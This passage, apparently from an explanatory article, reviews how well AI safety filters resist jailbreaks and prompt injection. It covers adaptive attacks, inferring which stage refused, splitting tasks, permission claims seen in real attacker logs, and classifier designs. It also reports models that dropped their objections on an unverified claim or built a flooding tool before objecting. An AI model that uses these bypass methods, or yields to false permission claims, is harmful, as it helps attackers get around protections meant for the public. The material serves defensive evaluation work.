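Developers instead measure recall on collections of known attacks. A fixed collection is easy to use and lets them compare filters on the same prompts, but it overstates protection for two reasons. First, developers can train the filter on those prompts or similar ones. Second, recall is an average over the whole list, so it doesn't account for attackers searching for the prompts the filter misses. If the school's filter blocks 990 of 1,000 ways of asking for an essay, its recall on that list is 99%, but a pupil who finds one of the other ten can use it every week and share it with the class.

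The ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* made errors on 9% to 28% of prompts from the public collection JailbreakBench, depending on the category. On 28 new prompts framed as corporate business, their error rate was 97%. Part of this gap may come from mislabeled prompts. One of the paper's examples of a hard new attack is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a guard could reasonably allow.

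*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the largest test of adaptive attacks. It retested 12 published defences, including four filters as well as defences based on special prompts, extra training and hidden checks. In the original papers, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, success rates exceeded 90% against most of them.

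The program used against the filters repeatedly proposed a text, observed the result and asked a language model to improve on the best attempts so far. It had up to 800 tries per task and received the filter's verdict and confidence score each time. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The fixed attack was a standard template supplied with the benchmark.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
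|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones, making it the clearest example of the danger of a fixed test. It did give some protection, since attackers needed more tries. But the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it, and a looser threshold might have removed much of that protection. Prompt Guard and Model Armor did little even against the fixed attack.

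With GPT-5 Mini as the main model, the fixed attack failed every time even with no filter, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a filter with this model using only the fixed attack could have reported perfect protection even if the filter did nothing.

The filter tests used prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The hidden goal was often something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is harder to recognise as malicious than an open request for something dangerous. The attack success rates may therefore overstate how often filters fail against jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against two of the other defences, which did target jailbreaks, but neither is a filter. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They still consider filters useful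 against unsophisticated attackers.

### What attackers learn from a refusal

An adaptive attacker needs feedback, and most filters provide some. If the school's filter refuses instantly with a stock message, but the main model takes a few seconds to write a polite refusal, a pupil can tell which of them refused.

An attack can be much quicker if the attacker can tell whether the filter or the model stopped each attempt. Suppose one phrasing in 100 gets past the filter, one in 100 persuades the model, and the two are independent. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who knows where it failed can find wording that passes the filter, keep it, and vary the rest until the model complies. That takes about 100 + 100 = 200 tries, provided that the two parts still work when combined.

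McKenzie and colleagues used this approach against a model with filters on its input and output. It succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests, while a strong conventional attack succeeded on none. They recommend that services make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. Response times can also reveal that a filter blocked a request, so they advise running every request through every stage, even after one stage has flagged it. To make it harder for attackers to practice elsewhere, services should restrict access to their filters and closely related models, and train the filters on private data or from an unpublished model.

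These measures have drawbacks. Pipelines that run the cheapest checks first save money by stopping once a request is blocked, and running every stage loses that saving. Refusing without giving a reason also makes it harder for a pupil with an honest question to rephrase it. Finally, no service can hide a successful attack from the attacker, who can see the answer.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

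Operators often justify several filters by multiplication. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. For two filters that check the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the filters together miss 5.5% of attacks instead of 1%.

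Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same dangerous action. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one judge with a set of text-matching rules worked better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

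Two different kinds of check thus gave more protection than two of the same kind, even though the rules were less accurate than the second judge. Improving one layer does not always improve the whole system. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. Yang tested prepared examples, without an adaptive attacker. Somebody who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in one collection outside their intended area.

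Prompt guards also make some of the same mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, and at least seven of them gave the wrong answer on 291 prompts. Adding another of the ten as a second guard would often not have helped with these prompts, most of which used role-play or posed as research.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older model, and adapted the attack to each one. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but two runs of the attack with no safeguard overlapped just as closely in which requests succeeded. Much of the overlap therefore seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a further weakness or failed independently.

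Of the seven safeguards, a guard model provided nearly all the protection, cutting the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five had no measurable effect. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote the prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model with a thirtieth of the search budget.

False alarms accumulate even when extra layers add little protection, because each layer can block a harmless request on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, but the complete stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. The rate predicted by combining the separate measurements was 60%.

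### Logs from real attackers

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs and other files left behind by people who had used AI tools for hacking and fraud. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission. Some said they owned the target system, and others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty programme, which pays people to report security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

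A filter that reads only the conversation cannot check whether a user's claim of permission is true. One user planned to email tens of millions of addresses. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then withdrew its objection after the user claimed that the recipients had signed up for an old website. At the school, a pupil could write, "Mr Hall said I can use you for this essay," whether or not Mr Hall had said so. Blocking all such claims would also stop people who do have permission. A Talos researcher acknowledged this difficulty in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), noting that models have to support professional security testers.

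Other users split tasks over several sessions or files. The operators of one toolkit divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents and described each job in neutral words, and Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Some models did object. One kept declining to help attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, so the user switched to a model without safety training. Another objected to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after writing a working version.

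Talos obtained the files because their owners had accidentally exposed them online, so the sample over-represents careless users and may leave out skilled ones who hide their logs. The post describes selected cases without giving the number of users, requests or refusals, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Its cases come from hacking, fraud and security research, and some users may have been authorised testers. The logs record the main models' replies but generally do not show whether a separate filter had checked the prompt.

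Elaborate methods may be more common elsewhere. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* describes logs containing jailbreak attempts and repeatedly reworked prompts, recovered from an intrusion into government-related systems. But in the Talos logs, plain claims were enough in several real operations, a weakness that a test made up only of elaborate jailbreaks would miss.

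### Errors by automated judges

An automated judge's mistakes can hide much of the difference between two defences. If s is the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge recognises and b the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is

measured rate = a·s + b·(1 − s).

If a judge correctly counts 90% of harmful replies as successful attacks (a) and wrongly counts 5% of harmless ones (b), it can understate how well a defence works. When a defence cuts the true success rate from 20% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 22% to about 6%, so a twentyfold improvement looks less than fourfold. At the lower rate, about 85% of the successes the judge counts are false, for the same reason that most of a filter's flags are false when harm is rare. A judge that misses harmful replies can also make a weak defence look strong.

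Even careful labelling leaves considerable disagreement. Ovalle and colleagues labelled training data with a jury of several language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. If labels of similar quality were used to compare two filters, a difference of one or two percentage points would mean little.

An automated search makes judge errors more serious because it can learn to exploit them. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. Text designed to fool an output filter might also fool the judge, so McKenzie and colleagues removed that text from the replies before scoring them.

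Test results also depend on how a miss is defined. Some of the checks Yang tested could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Counting these referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions.

### What a fair test reports

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. But the people made many attempts, and the program had only one run per scenario. The share of individual submissions that succeed can be even more misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition rewarded short prompts, so people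 with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting new versions, which could raise the rate.

A test report should also state what the attacker knew and could observe. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Operators should assume that a determined attacker will eventually learn how a widely used filter works.

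Evaluations need to report a filter's results on harmful requests alongside the share of harmless requests it blocks at the same settings. McKenzie and colleagues set their filters to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. This favoured the defence, so the attack's success is more convincing than it would have been against looser filters. Testing on deliberately difficult harmless prompts can exaggerate how often a filter would interrupt ordinary users, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends adjusting for the traffic a service receives and reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

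Finally, a test should measure whether the attacker got anything useful. A reply that begins "Here is your essay" and continues with three vague sentences would not help a pupil much. McKenzie and colleagues counted only replies that their judge gave the maximum harmfulness score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the detail in an attacker's answers with the detail a model without safeguards would provide. It tests whether a single jailbreak can get at least half that detail on all eight test questions.

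## Filters that read the whole exchange

A filter that reads the assistant's replies as well as the pupil's messages can recognise a finished essay, even if the pupil asked for it in cipher or only wrote "Join them up". It still misses a task that the pupil splits into parts and assembles elsewhere, because each answer is harmless alone.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic has published detailed tests of several versions of such a filter. Its 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals. The school's version could permit explaining the July crisis and forbid writing text for graded work. Without the permitted list, the filter blocks too many harmless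 requests on nearby topics.

A language model without harmlessness training then writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes applying several rewritings to the same example. They also have a model invent new attacks, some of them long or spread over several messages. When the rules change, the developers can generate a new training set from the new list.

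The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier reads only the reply. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if that estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read the reply as the model writes it, but the system cannot take back text it has already shown.

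To train the output classifier, the developers add up its errors at every point in a reply:

loss = λ · L(text) + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1 to T.

In this formula, y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, pₖ is the estimate after k of the T tokens, and BCE is a penalty that grows when the classifier is confidently wrong. L(text) is the error in predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. At first pₖ is the latest estimate, but during training it shifts towards the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter is used, since a single high estimate ends the reply.

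### The prototype and the usable version

The best-known result comes from a prototype, which people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. To earn up to $15,000, they had to find one method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

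None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some used harmless-sounding versions of the questions, and others contained very long answers that scored points through volume. One apparent success came from a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

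The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a product. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation, with a longer list of permitted topics and different thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which could be due to chance. The 23.7% increase in computation was also measured on this version. The paper's headline figures therefore describe two systems. Human attackers had spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the second version had undergone only automated tests.

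In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version limited to chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days of the week-long test. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The demonstration was easier to attack than a real service because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

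### Reading the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking the prompt and the reply separately. An attacker could scatter parts of a request through harmless text, which the input classifier missed, or have the model answer in substitute words whose meaning was clear only from the prompt. For example, the pupil might ask for the essay as a story about quarrelling shopkeepers, with each shop standing for an empire, and the output classifier would receive only the story.

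These attacks also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a poor answer, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaces both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply alongside the prompt in small batches of tokens as the model writes. The classifier can learn from the prompt which empire each shop stands for, and it can recognise scattered pieces more easily once the model starts to assemble them. Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this job without any special training. The change increased the compute needed for filtering by half,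 because a larger model now had to read the output too.

### Cheap first checks on internal activations

To save computation, Anthropic's next version put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost, and sent only the suspicious 10% of traffic to the larger one. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying anybody. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the pair costs about

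1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Any further large saving had to come from the first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, traces this kind of cascade to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a cheap layer quickly rejected most of the candidates.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. While the main model writes, it computes internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

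p = σ(W · ψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W and b are the learned values, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

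Training the probe is harder than running it because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A forbidden essay and an honest explanation may open with the same sentence. If training pushed every token towards the final label, the probe would learn to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error by

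wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₖ),

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t, before σ converts it, and the sum runs over all positions. If two positions score −2 and 3, their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. Training then concentrates on the part of a reply that looks harmful and leaves the innocent opening alone. In a harmless reply, the same weighting punishes a confident false alarm severely.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which contributes 45% of the combined score.

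### Four versions compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports attacks on all four designs. An attack method is "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and universal if it gets answers to all eight. Figures in the cost column are relative to the older system, which is set at 100.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk methods | Universal methods | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
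|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found their only high-risk method after 30 hours. The universal method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four methods against the older system took an average of 27 hours each. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

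The counts are too small to rank the four designs. If the exchange classifier and the older system were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. The figure is about 15% for the final system. Pooling the three newer systems lowers it to about 5%, which is moderate evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards as testing went on.

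The drop in compute is much clearer than the drop in refusals, which is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in its first paper, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. At 0.05%, the filter would block 500 of every million requests, some of them correctly.

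### Stopping a conversation at the right reply

In a long conversation, a filter also has to act at the right time. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines that time as the first reply that, together with everything before it, would give the user enough to carry out the harmful aim. In the school conversation, this is the reply to "Join them up". Stopping the pupil at the first question about the war would refuse legitimate help, while waiting until after the fifth reply would let the essay through.

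The TurnGate monitor reads the conversation and the assistant's draft reply, then passes or blocks the draft before the user sees it. Its developers generated 16,000 dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. Half were successful attacks, each labelled at the reply that completed the harm, and half were harmless conversations with similar vocabulary. They used most of these dialogues to train a model with 4 billion parameters, rewarding it for blocking at the labelled reply and penalising it for misses, false alarms and early blocks.

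The table gives percentages on dialogues that the researchers held back from training.

| Monitor | Text it reads | Attacks missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right reply | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Conversation and draft | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Conversation and draft | 78.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversation and draft | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
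| GPT-5.2 | User's messages only | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 35.2 |
| TurnGate | Conversation and draft | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 16.6 |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. It also stopped one in six harmless conversations. Those conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but a chemistry teacher might well have some legitimate conversations stopped.

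Giving a monitor more of the conversation did not help on its own. GPT-5.2 missed nearly twice as many attacks when it read the whole conversation as when it read only the user's messages, though it also raised half as many false alarms. The two setups used different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs the replies, but their main results do not include a version of TurnGate trained without replies. The results more clearly show the value of labelling the exact reply. A monitor trained on one label per conversation missed only 8.9% of attacks, but it blocked 62.9% of attacks too early and stopped 39.1% of harmless conversations.

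An attacker who could change tactics after each block succeeded against TurnGate 26% of the time with one round of five attempts, and nearly 68% of the time with five rounds. Against a competing monitor that infers the user's intent, the attacker succeeded about 77% of the time after five rounds.

Designs also differ in how quickly they can act. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that evaluates each reply only after it has been sent and uses the result on the next turn. *THRD* argues that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes a harmful task, but the essay in the school example arrives in one reply. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) runs three checks before the main model answers and a fourth on the answer, so it can withhold the essay, as can TurnGate. Both need the finished draft, so the user has to wait for it. Anthropic's filter can interrupt a reply partway through, but the user may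 already have seen the opening.

Recall figures therefore depend on how early the monitor must decide. *Conf-Guard* (2026) measures success in two ways, by counting conversations that continue past the first harmful reply or past the first malicious request. A monitor that decides only after seeing the reply can do well on the first measure but badly on the second.

### Safeguards on current models

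The probe-and-classifier design now protects some of the most capable public models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes its use for cybersecurity. The company weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model uses tools, because those allow the most widespread abuse. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, so a user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

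In a test of writing software exploits, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, and an attacker may keep whatever the model produced before then. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could work for up to 400 turns, split a task into parts and go back after a block. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards. The filter therefore resists split tasks fairly well when the parts stay within one session. 10a Labs, an outside tester, also noticed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

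In a public competition, people tried about 100,000 times to jailbreak Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak and only two methods that worked on single tasks. The participants had no programming access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, so a well-equipped attacker would have had an easier time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress against Fable 5. Its testers got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models. The competition required whole tasks, which may be why 1,000 hours of effort there produced so little.

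Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", which does not rule out less severe ones. The company says the new safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more easily than those on its Opus 5 model.

OpenAI also combines refusal training with classifiers, some of which read activations, and has improved how its safeguards use context from other conversations. In the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures mainly reflect the models' training, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's results for its filters. OpenAI says Astra is also harder to jailbreak over long conversations and refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.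 Both companies have since released newer versions.

Public claims of a jailbreak are hard for outsiders to check. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A screenshot of an answer would not settle such a dispute, because the answer may have come from Opus 4.8 after the classifiers worked as intended, or it may contain nothing the rules forbid.

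### Expert time and the price of protection

The case for these filters depends on how much work they add for an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. UKTN (2025) reported that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

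A filter that takes an expert several hours to bypass may stop many of the people in the logs that Cisco Talos examined, who mostly just claimed to have permission, but it will not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. Partial protection also helps more when a harmful task has many steps. In a simple model from the first Anthropic paper, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a task needs detailed answers to ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But retries would raise this figure, and steps are not independent if the same method works on them.

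Experts also have to find a working method only once. After somebody publishes it, the next attacker can copy it in minutes. Anthropic expects its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Protection then depends on how soon the company learns of the method, and an attacker who keeps it private can go on using it.

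The opposing view is that such filters work only in a few narrow subjects and would be impractical for general moderation. TurnGate's results support the first claim. The version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, while the version trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. When tested on chemistry, training on cybersecurity instead of chemistry raised misses from 11.8% to 41.2% and false alarms from 2.6% to 26.1%. The trade association techUK notes in its summary that the UK institute's results also varied widely between developers and between kinds of misuse.

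The burden on some users is greater than the 0.05% refusal rate suggests. According to SecurityWeek, up to 5% of early Fable 5 sessions switched to the older model. The two rates measure different things, because a session can contain many requests, and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects and deliberately block some legitimate security work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad. He adds that users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

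Covering more subjects would block more harmless requests. A service with 20 filters, each wrongly blocking a different 0.05% of harmless requests, would block 1% of them, or 10,000 in every million. Developers would also have to write rules, generate examples and pay people to attack the filter for each subject. A company may accept this for weapons or large-scale hacking, where one successful attack could do great damage, but few would for insults or homework.

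Most operators also cannot build the cheapest version, a probe, themselves, because it needs the main model's activations, which customers who use the model through an online service do not receive. The school could write a constitution for homework and train its own exchange classifier, but it would have to pay for a second model to read every reply. It could get a probe only by hosting an open model or by persuading the developer to add graded essays to the list.
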